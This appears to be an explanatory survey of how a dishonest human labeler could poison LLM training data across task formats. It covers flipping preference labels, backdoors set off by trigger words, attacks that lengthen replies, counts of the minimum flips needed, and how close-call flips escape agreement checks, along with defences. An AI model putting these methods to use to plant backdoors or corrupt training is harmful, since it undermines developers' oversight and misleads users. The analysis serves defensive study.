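# How much control each annotation task format gives a malicious labeler

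## What a labeler can change in a training example

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train them further on a much smaller set of data that companies pay people to produce. Some of these workers write questions or example answers, while others compare replies or try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. A labeler is anyone whose judgements or writing become training data in this way.

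A dishonest labeler can submit items that pull the model towards the labeler's own goal, which security researchers call data poisoning. The labeler's leverage is how far a given number of these items moves the model towards that goal. This leverage depends in part on the task format, meaning what the company asks the labeler to produce, because training uses a written answer quite differently from a choice of the better of two replies.

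### How training uses human work

After its first stage of training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which a labeler writes an answer to a prompt and the pair forms a demonstration. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to that answer, so every word the labeler typed becomes a target for the model to reproduce. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over all demonstrations, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the labeler's answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ in response to $x$.

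Comparing answers is often easier than writing good ones, so developers collect comparisons as well. The model produces two replies to one prompt and a labeler marks the better one, which gives a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the reward. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two rewards into a probability:

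$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The function $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 2.

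Training adjusts the rewards to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of the loss that isolates the labeler's contribution. The label $s$ is $1$ if the labeler preferred $y_1$ and $-1$ if not, and the loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma\big(s\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)$. In a label flip, the labeler marks the worse reply as preferred without editing any text, which changes only the sign of $s$.

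Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards answers that score well. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and scaled by the constant $\beta$. No person judges replies at this stage, so a labeler's choices reach the language model only through the reward model, although the labeler's prompts may reach it directly if the developer reuses them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, expected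 RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning because the attacker can neither choose nor mislabel the replies that the model generates during reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. It gives each reply $y$ an implied reward

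$$g(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

and puts the gap between two such rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO began. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs, and $\beta$ again controls how far the model may drift. The implied reward $g(x,y)$ is positive when the model has become more likely to give reply $y$ than it was before DPO.

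Each DPO step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, scaled by a weight that is larger when the model's current ranking fits the label worse. At the start of training, all the implied rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. If the model later favours the better reply of some pair by a gap of 2, an honest label has a weight of about 0.12 and a flipped label about 0.88, roughly seven times as much. The same arithmetic holds for the reward model in RLHF. Honest pairs normally outnumber flipped ones by far more than seven to one, so a few flips need not change much. Still, a tampered item that contradicts what the model has learned affects training more than its share of the dataset would suggest.

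DPO trains the model directly to produce the preferred reply, whereas RLHF uses the replies to teach a reward model what to score highly. Who wrote the replies therefore matters more in DPO.

Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes doesn't require pairs of replies. Training with a method such as KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, relative to a reference model.

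### Prompt, reply and judgement

Each of these training examples has a prompt, one or more replies, and a judgement on the replies. In a demonstration the judgement is implicit, since the answer counts as good because it is in the dataset. The table below shows who usually supplies each part in seven task formats.

| Task format | Prompt | Reply | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Company supplies it | Model writes both | **Labeler** picks one |
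| Ranking | Company supplies it | Model writes several | **Labeler** puts them in order |
| Rating | Company supplies it | Model writes it | **Labeler** gives a score |
| Prompt writing | **Labeler** writes it | Model or another labeler writes it | Another labeler or a reward model |
| Red-team conversation | **Labeler** writes every turn | Model writes two per turn | **Labeler** marks the more harmful one |
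| Demonstration | **Labeler** writes it, or company supplies it | **Labeler** writes it | Tacit: the answer counts as good |
| Rubric | Company usually supplies it | Model writes it | **Labeler** writes the weighted criteria, and a grader applies them |

The red-team row follows the set-up in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), where workers held open-ended conversations with an assistant to make it misbehave. They marked one reply in each pair as more harmful, and at the end of each conversation they rated how well their attempt had gone. Ordinary users who vote on replies don't fit exactly into any one row. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a user who chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model always writes the reply.

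A labeler who controls the prompt can choose which inputs a tampered example affects. Many poisoning attacks rely on a trigger, a word or phrase that sets off a hidden behaviour (the backdoor). A labeler who writes prompts can include an unusual trigger, while one who only compares replies is limited to the words and topics already in the assigned prompts.

A labeler who writes replies can teach behaviour that the model never produces on its own, but one who only judges replies can reward only what the model already produces at least some of the time. If neither reply in a comparison contains the behaviour the labeler wants, flipping the label cannot add it.

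### Who did what in two real collections

The grid shows how companies usually arrange the work, but the arrangement can vary widely even between projects with the same aim. For example, two data collections from 2022, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, had the same aim but arranged the work very differently.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts and all of the answers. The other prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For the reward model, they wrote 6,623 of about 33,200 prompts and ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt. OpenAI then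 split each ranking into pairs. The labelers also rated outputs from 1 to 7, but OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings and used the ratings for evaluation. For reinforcement learning, all 31,144 training prompts came from customers, and no person labeled anything.

In that collection, labelers sometimes wrote an instruction together with several worked examples of it, and OpenAI built multiple demonstrations from one such instruction by sampling different sets of examples. A single submission could therefore become several training items, which complicates any count of tampered items.

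Before hiring contractors, OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers on sensitive content and on rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. It also scored their answers to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. A capable saboteur could pass these tests because they measure skill and judgement. Once hired, the labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had the same worker write a message to the model and choose between two replies. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so each choice also shaped the context of the next, and a conversation typically included about four choices. Workers in the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while those in the red-team task chose the more harmful one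 and training favoured the other. Workers also rated the strength of their preference, and Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest rating, so a worker could keep a pair out of the dataset as well as decide which reply training favoured.

When Anthropic drew up its list of regular workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. If that held across the main dataset of roughly 140,000 comparisons, each would have contributed about 5,600 on average. Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing but did not filter them by the quality of their labels, on the theory that people who write interesting dialogues also judge replies well. It later found that workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

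Anthropic then reused 137,000 of the workers' prompts for reinforcement learning, along with 369,000 that a language model had generated from examples of human queries. Labelers had written a little over a quarter of the prompts at that stage, compared with none at OpenAI. The trigger-word attack that Rando and Tramèr simulated on the Anthropic data assumes that labelers' prompts are reused in this way.

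Rando and Tramèr point out that one person could write the prompt and another could judge the replies, and that Bai and colleagues did not try this because a single worker per prompt gave good results. Splitting the work this way would be awkward in a live conversation, because the judge's choice determines which reply the conversation continues from. It would be much easier for single questions and for red-team conversations that someone judges afterwards.

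### The attacker and the attacker's goal

The attacker here is a paid labeler hired in the ordinary way. The attacker sees the instructions, the assigned items and the model's replies to them, and can submit dishonest work on those items. The attacker cannot access the training code, the model's parameters or other labelers' submissions, and does not know which items will survive filtering or how large the final dataset will be.

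*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors and that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors, but adds that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning web pages. The concentration in the Anthropic data suggests that one steady worker can supply a meaningful share of a dataset. Experiments that simply alter a stored dataset do not test whether a saboteur could keep that up for months under review.

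Experiments often grant the attacker more knowledge than a labeler has. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows: white-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system and its training data, black-box attacks assume little or none, and gray-box attacks lie between. A labeler is near the black-box end. Kusaka and colleagues call the labeler who can change only the preference label arguably the most realistic case, but they also give their attacker access to the whole labeled dataset and calculate the smallest set of labels to flip. This white-box selection shows what a worst-case adversary could do with a given number of flips, and an ordinary labeler should expect to achieve less.

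The attacker's aim matters as much as their access. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to plant a particular behaviour that appears in response to a trigger or whenever a certain subject comes up. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, calls the first "alignment deterioration" and the second "content injection".

Of these, general damage looks like the harder goal for one person. Preference data is already noisy, as the agreement rates of 63% and 73% show, and a labeler who flips choices at random adds only a little more similar noise. Developers also test general quality, so they would probably notice a clear decline. A planted behaviour needs consistent signals on a narrow set of prompts, where few honest items counteract them, and ordinary tests may never include those prompts. This argument is based on how training works and does not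 establish how many items either goal takes.

### Measuring success

The poisoning rate is the share of training items that the attacker tampered with, and the poison count is the number of those items. Published rates aren't always directly comparable because their denominators vary. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, built a supervised fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and reported the rate as a share of those 4,500. Their 2% rate therefore means 90 poisoned examples, or about 0.4% of the full set.

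The number of examples a labeler tampers with is usually more informative than their share of the dataset, because a person can complete only so many items whatever the dataset's size. The number may also better predict the effect. Souly and colleagues trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They saw the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They did not test preference pairs, where honest and tampered items may compete more directly.

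The attack success rate is how often the finished model shows the attacker's intended behaviour in tests. Sanderson and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from a test set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}$, $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the same prompt with the trigger added, $\pi_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model at the end of training and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of behaviours the attacker wants. For an attack without a trigger, $\mathcal{T}$ leaves the prompt as it is. The figure means little without a baseline from a model that saw no tampered data, because some models will show the behaviour anyway.

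It also matters which model the experimenters tested. Some results cover only the reward model, which is usually measured by its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it scores the better reply above the worse one. Accuracy well below 50% on prompts with the trigger means the attacker has reversed the ranking for those prompts. But corrupting the reward model is only an intermediate step, and Rando and Tramèr found it surprisingly hard to transfer a backdoor from the reward model to the language model.

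The last measure is behaviour on untampered prompts, which indicates whether the developer would notice the attack. Souly and colleagues report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. Hillel and colleagues run a short general-knowledge test before and after the attack. An attacker who wants to plant a behaviour succeeds fully only if the model also does well on these tests. If the attacker wants general damage, the fall in ordinary performance is the result to measure, and the attack success rate adds little.

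## Pairwise comparison: choosing between two replies

A labeler who just compares two replies can tamper only by flipping the label. How far a flip moves the model being trained depends largely on how the two replies differ. A simple linear model makes this relationship precise.

### What one flip does

Suppose we describe each reply with a list of numbers called features, such as its safety and its length. The model has one adjustable weight for each feature, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Let $z$ be the first reply's features minus the second's. The dot product $\theta \cdot z$, which multiplies each difference by its weight and sums the results, measures how strongly the model favours the first reply.

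Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for models of this kind. Leaving out a constant that comes from the reference model, the loss on one pair is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(s\,\beta\,\theta \cdot z)$$

where $s$ is again the label, $1$ for the first reply and $-1$ for the second. Training computes the gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights the opposite way. If the first reply is better, an honest label gives the gradient $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\theta \cdot z)\,z$ and a flipped one gives $+\beta\,\sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot z)\,z$. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$ for every $t$, the flip changes the gradient by

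$$\beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot z) + \sigma(-\beta\,\theta \cdot z)\big]\,z = \beta z$$

whatever $\theta$ is. This fits the earlier example of a pair with a gap of 2. There the flip removes a pull of 0.12 towards the better reply and adds a pull of 0.88 towards the worse one, which makes 1 in total. The omitted constant cancels in the same way, and the same result holds for a linear reward model in RLHF.

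The labeler picks the sign of this change, and whoever writes the replies picks $z$.

### An example with three features

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and each reply has three features, which are safety and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a brand feature that is 1 if the reply mentions a certain product and 0 otherwise. In one pair, the better reply has safety 0.9 and length 0.2, the worse one has safety 0.3 and length 0.7, and neither mentions the product. Then $z = (0.6, -0.5, 0)$. A flip pushes the weights in the direction $(-0.6, 0.5, 0)$, so the model comes to favour longer and less safe replies. A labeler who wanted only longer replies would do better to flip a pair of equally safe replies, where $z$ might be $(0, -0.5, 0)$.

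The brand weight doesn't change in either case. If no pair in the dataset differs in brand mentions, the third entry of every $z$ is zero, and no number of flips can change that weight.

One written reply can make the model favour a product. Suppose someone adds a single pair whose replies differ only in that the preferred one mentions the product, so that $z = (0, 0, 1)$. No other pair affects the brand weight, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model limits it. If training minimises the sum of the losses plus a penalty of $0.05\,\|\theta\|^2$, the brand weight settles at about 1.6. The model is then about five times as likely to give a reply that mentions the product as an otherwise identical reply that doesn't. A labeler who chooses the prompt as well as the preferred reply may be able to get this difference by asking the model for it, as Hillel and colleagues did.

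Flipped labels can change the weight of a feature that varies within pairs, but they have to outweigh the honest labels on that feature. Suppose that 100 pairs differ only in safety, by 1 each, and that every honest label favours the safer reply. At a safety weight of zero, each honest pair contributes $-0.5$ to the gradient, or $-50$ in total, and each flip adds 1 to that total. Making the model indifferent to safety therefore takes 50 flips, half the data. With 1,000 such pairs, it would take 500. If only four pairs differed in a feature, two flips would be enough.

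Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the untampered loss at the weights the attacker wants. The flips must cancel this gradient. If each reply's feature vector has norm at most 1, a single flip contributes at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\| / (2\beta)$ flips. The effect of $K$ flips grows in proportion to $K$ if the pairs all differ in the same way, but only with $\sqrt{K}$ if they differ in unrelated ways, so 100 scattered flips move the gradient no further than 10 aligned ones. For some targets no set of $K$ flips is enough, and Yang and colleagues give conditions under which a developer could rule out any attack of that size.

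### Where the linear picture may fail

Neural networks don't have a fixed list of features. The cancellation still works, but the gradient of the gap between the two replies replaces $\beta z$. Because this gradient changes as the network learns, neither the attacker nor the defender can calculate the exact effect of a flip before training.

A network also shares its parameters across all prompts, so a flip on one subject can change replies on another. The claim that flips can't teach brand mentions is therefore weaker for a real model. Consistently choosing replies with a promotional tone might make the model mention products more often, even if no reply in the dataset named one. The flip-only experiments below don't test this, because the flips in each one favour a property that some replies already had.

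There is one direct comparison of linear and neural models. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked one reward model of each kind, both trained on the same 4,500 comparisons of Amazon product reviews. The attack succeeded completely against the neural model with 5% of the labels flipped and against the linear one with 10%. If that pattern is general, results from linear models understate what flipped labels can do.

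### Promoting one particular reply

In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model score one chosen item above or below the others in the data. The attacker could flip a limited number of labels and change nothing else. To make the task hard, the researchers promoted the item that an untampered reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest.

For language models, they trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public dataset in which people marked the less harmful of two replies. They flipped the labels of the pairs whose losing reply was most similar to the target. With 0.3% of the labels flipped (about 90, if all 30,000 comparisons went into training), the attack succeeded 100% of the time in both directions, and the reward model's accuracy on other pairs hardly fell. They did only one run because training is expensive.

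Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to repetition. The dataset has a limited set of prompts and replies, so the target and near-copies of it appear in many pairs. In the linear model, these pairs have almost the same $z$, so the flips add up and have few honest labels on that reply to outweigh. A dataset with more varied replies would probably be harder to attack this way.

They then ran reinforcement learning with the poisoned reward model. Without tampering, the language model chose a randomly selected target reply less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of labels raised this to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%. An attacker can therefore make the finished model give a specific existing reply.

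Results in the other domains varied widely. For a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, with 1,250 training pairs, flipping 1% of labels (about a dozen) demoted the best movement almost every time, but promoting the worst one about 90% of the time required flipping 10%. For two other simulated robots, promotion succeeded only a little over half the time even with 10% of labels flipped. The share of labels an attacker must flip therefore depends on the dataset and the target as much as on the task format.

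### Making replies longer

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an attack with a broader goal. It aims to make a model give longer replies to every prompt, which would raise costs for users who pay by length, without making the model noticeably less safe. Their method, RankPoison, first keeps only the pairs in which the preferred reply is shorter. From these it keeps the pairs whose two replies get almost equal scores from an untampered reward model, so that a flip does little damage to safety. It then flips the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length.

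In the three-feature example, this means looking for pairs where the safety entry of $z$ is near zero and the length entry is large.

Wang and colleagues used the full version of PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 330,000 items, and LLaMA-7B trained with PPO. The table shows the results with 5% of labels flipped. They also tried flipping labels at random among the pairs that passed the first step.

| Labels used for the reward model | Average reply (tokens) | Reply longer than the untampered model's | Harmful replies |
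|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, random choice among suitable pairs | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| 5% flipped, RankPoison without the safety step | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

The attack had a moderate effect. Replies grew by about a third on average, but the model still gave a shorter or equally long reply to about a quarter of prompts. With 1% of labels flipped, neither version of the attack made replies longer on half of the prompts. RankPoison needed to flip about 3% of labels to do so, or roughly 10,000 in this dataset.

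The result also depends on the model and data. LLaMA-13B behaved much like LLaMA-7B, but on OPT-6.7B, which was poorly aligned to begin with, RankPoison produced longer replies only half of the time. On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, RankPoison produced longer replies 69.1% of the time, while random flips had no visible effect on length. Wang and colleagues also flipped 5% of labels to favor replies with more exclamation marks. Exclamation marks then appeared at a rate of 76.3%, against 1.7% for the untampered model. Style is apparently easier to manipulate than length, perhaps because honest labelers have few opinions about punctuation, so their labels do little to counteract the flips.

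### A trigger that was already in the prompts

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to make replies longer only when the question contained the word "How". Many questions in the dataset already contain the word, so the attacker still edited no text and only had to flip labels on those questions.

The poisoned model gave longer replies than the untampered one to 70.2% of the prompts with "How" and to 54.4% of the others. The trigger had some effect, but part of the change also appeared on ordinary prompts, where the share of harmful replies rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. A developer who tested prompts with the trigger separately would see that the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer reply fell from 71.0% to 60.2%.

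A labeler who only compares replies can therefore plant a kind of backdoor, but has few good triggers to choose from. Common words work badly because ordinary users would set off the backdoor all the time. A rare word would work better, but the labeler can't count on seeing one often enough to plant the backdoor.

### Flips under DPO

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make models trained with DPO generally harmful. The experiments used 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and three models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. One version of the attack only flipped labels, and the other also added a trigger at the end of the prompt.

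When Pathmanathan and colleagues tested flips alone on Mistral, the attack needed a very large number of them. Flipping 25% of the data (about 10,600 pairs), chosen by white-box selection, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Randomly flipping half the data leaves no consistent signal about harmlessness, as in the example with 100 pairs, so the attack came close to wiping out the labels. The researchers call 25% impractical in the real world.

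Their selection method first trains a model on the untampered data, then ranks the pairs by how strongly that model favours the better reply. In the linear case, the strength of this preference is $\beta\,\theta \cdot z$. The highest-ranked pairs are those whose $z$ extends furthest along the direction the model has learned, so flipping their labels undoes that learning fastest.

Adding a trigger made the attack take much less effort, but it requires more control because the attacker must be able to edit the prompt. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. Each figure is the difference between the scores that a reward model trained on clean data gave to a model's replies with and without the trigger. A higher figure means a stronger backdoor.

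| Model | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5% of the data (about 212 pairs) was enough when the pairs were selected, against 4 to 5% when they were not, which is close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed in RLHF. The comparison holds for Llama 2 when GPT-4 rates the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5, with ratings of 3.42 for 0.5% selected and 3.43 for 4% random. By the measure in the table, it took about 1% selected pairs to match or beat 4% random pairs in all three models, so selection still reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of about four.

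Even flipping randomly chosen pairs with a trigger worked better than flipping selected pairs without one, probably because the trigger appears only in tampered prompts, where no honest labels counteract the flips.

They also found that models were easier to poison when $\beta$ was low. A lower $\beta$ lets the whole model drift further from its starting point. It also reduces the effect of a flip, which is $\beta z$, but it reduces the effect of honest pairs by the same factor.

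### The smallest number of flips

Kusaka and colleagues asked in November 2025 how few flips could achieve the same result as a given attack. In a linear reward model, the labels affect the trained weights only through a sum, to which each pair adds or subtracts its $z$, depending on its label. Any two sets of flips with the same sum therefore produce the same model. An attacker can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for a smaller set of flips with the same sum as an existing attack.

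This helps only if there are many more pairs than features, since otherwise few other combinations give the same sum. In tests on synthetic data, it began to reduce the number of flipped labels when there were about five times as many pairs as features. Kusaka and colleagues also proved that adding features to a fixed set can't reduce the number of labels an attacker must flip, which suggests that reward models with richer internal representations are somewhat harder to poison.

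They then applied the method to RankPoison with 5% of labels flipped and trained three language models with DPO. On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs, it removed between 8% and 13% of the flips, and replies stayed about as long as before or became longer. On Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, it removed between 20% and 30% of the flips, and the attack became weaker. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, the increase in reply length fell from 55% to 27%. On a dataset of 3,820 pairs, fewer than the number of features in the models, the method did not help.

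The best optimisation available in late 2025 reduced the share of labels an attacker must flip in Anthropic's data from 5% to between 3.5% and 4%. That is still about 5,600 to 6,400 flips, as many comparisons as one of Anthropic's regular workers labelled in total. No single worker could make them all, because they are spread across every contributor's work.

Yang and colleagues (May 2026) treat the attack as choosing a few vectors that add up to a target. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, so they give two approximate methods. Their tests on real data are small. In one, they flipped the labels on 7 of 50 pairs, calculated the model that would result, and checked whether the methods could work out which pairs to flip to get it. Both found exactly the right seven, one of them in about a ten-thousandth of a second. This shows that the search is easy for small problems,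 but because a solution was guaranteed to exist, it doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a goal of their own.

### How much depends on choosing the right pairs

In direct comparisons with random flips under DPO, selecting which labels to flip roughly halved the amount of data the attacker had to poison, or cut it to about a quarter when the attacker could also add a trigger. In RankPoison, selection raised the share of longer replies from 57% to 73%. How much of this gain a labeler could get without inside knowledge depends on how the flips are selected.

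RankPoison relies mostly on what a labeler can see. Anyone can tell which reply is longer, so the result for random flips among suitable pairs is a fair estimate of what an unsophisticated labeler could achieve with the same number of flips. A careful labeler could probably do better by flipping only when one reply is much longer and the two are about equally safe. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker doesn't need the developer's reward model. When they used a public moderation model to judge safety instead, replies were longer on 75.7% of prompts, slightly more than with the reward model.

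The rule Wu and colleagues used in the language experiment is also easy to imitate, since it amounts to choosing any reply that resembles the target. On the simulated robots and Atari games only, they also tested attackers who could see and change just part of the data, and their success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank. On the robots, not knowing the reward model's design made little difference.

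A labeler would find it much harder to copy the selection method for DPO, because it needs a model trained on the complete untampered dataset. The method also picks different pairs for different models. The most influential 0.5% for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, which shared 22% with each other. A labeler who doesn't know which model the company will train therefore has to corrupt closer to the share required when pairs are chosen at random, which is 50% for flips alone and 4 to 5% with a trigger.

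Even a labeler who could rank every pair perfectly by influence could flip only the pairs assigned to them. Suppose a labeler handles 4% of the dataset, the average for Anthropic's regular workers, and wants to flip 0.5% of the dataset. If the company assigns pairs at random, the labeler would receive only about 8 of the 212 most influential pairs in the DPO experiment. To flip 212 pairs, they would have to flip the most influential eighth of their own, and most of those would be much less influential than the top 212.

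### Why flips look like honest disagreement

Agreement rates were only about 73% for InstructGPT and 63% for Anthropic's data. A company that disagrees with a label therefore can't conclude that the labeler is dishonest, because it would also disagree with more than a quarter of honest labels.

A company could still look at a labeler's overall agreement rate. Suppose that honest labelers agree with each other 73% of the time and a saboteur flips a tenth of their items at random. The saboteur then agrees with an honest colleague on $0.9 \times 73\% + 0.1 \times 27\%$, or 68.4%, of items. For that drop to be two standard errors, the company would need about 400 items that both people labeled. If the honest rate is 63%, the saboteur's is 60.4% and the company would need about 1,400. Honest labelers also differ in skill and taste, so a drop of a few points would be weak evidence of sabotage.

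A saboteur who flips only close calls is even harder to catch. If honest labelers split evenly on a pair, choosing either reply leaves the agreement rate unchanged. The flip can still have a strong effect, because in the linear model its effect is $\beta z$ however close the call is. Choosing the longer of two equally good replies therefore gives a strong push towards length if their lengths are very different. Each choice looks reasonable, so the company can detect the sabotage only from a pattern across many items, such as the labeler nearly always picking the longer reply. The company has to think of checking for that pattern, and some honest labelers prefer long replies too.

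A saboteur who labeled 4% of the data and flipped a tenth of those labels would tamper with 0.4% of the dataset. That is more than the 0.3% that was enough to promote one reply in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but far less than the 3% that RankPoison needed to lengthen replies in general.

### Defences

Filters that look for unusual training examples have done poorly against flipped labels. On the language data, Wu and colleagues tried removing statistical outliers, removing the pairs with the highest loss, and training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single label. None of these had a significant effect on an attack that used 0.3% of the data. On the Amazon data, though, with 10% of labels flipped, differential privacy cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

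Even after Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, RankPoison lengthened 65.3% of replies, and the share of harmful replies rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. Honest but unusual judgements also have high loss, so high loss is a poor sign of tampering.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes a defence that limits the influence of the pairs where a flip could have the largest effect, without trying to identify which pairs were tampered with. In a linear model, flipping a pair can have an effect of at most $\beta\,\|z\|$. This limit is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the pair, so a developer can calculate it for every pair before training. One version, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest values, where $K$ is the most flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps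 those pairs but gives them less weight.

The test of the defence used 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which the paper describes as a stress test rather than a realistic rate. Scores are the KL divergence from a model trained on clean data, so lower is better. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect, ordinary DPO scored 0.155, Trim-K 0.018 and the softer version 0.064. The gain was much smaller against a targeted attack, where Trim-K scored 0.118 and DPO 0.130, both with an added penalty for drifting from the reference model.

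The defence also discards or discounts honest pairs, and the pairs with the largest $\|z\|$ tend to be informative. Yang and colleagues found that versions with the drift penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20 to 30% of labels, but that at lower rates the defence could do more damage than the attack. One dishonest labeler, or even several, would flip a share of labels in that lower range. The guarantees also cover only linear models, although the paper includes preliminary tests on small neural networks.

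Wu and colleagues suggest changing how companies collect the data instead. They note that about 70 people labeled the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so four dishonest ones could affect nearly 6% of it. Spreading the work over more people would reduce each person's share. Taking a majority vote among several labelers on each pair would also help. With three labelers per pair, a single saboteur decides the outcome only if the other two disagree, which happens roughly 27% of the time at InstructGPT's agreement rate. The company pays for three times as many labels and removes nearly three quarters of the saboteur's influence. The remaining influence is entirely on close calls, where a saboteur who wants longer replies would prefer to act anyway.

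## Ranking and rating: ordering or scoring several replies

Majority voting makes each judgement more expensive. A company can instead get more judgements from each labeler by asking them to rank several replies at once or to score each reply.

### From one ranking to many pairs

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine replies to each prompt because this collected comparisons faster. Every two replies in a ranking became a preference pair, with the higher one marked as preferred, so a ranking of $K$ replies gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. For example, ranking four replies in the order A, B, C, D gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

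| Replies | Preference pairs | Possible orders | Information in one ranking | Pairs reversed by moving the last reply to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
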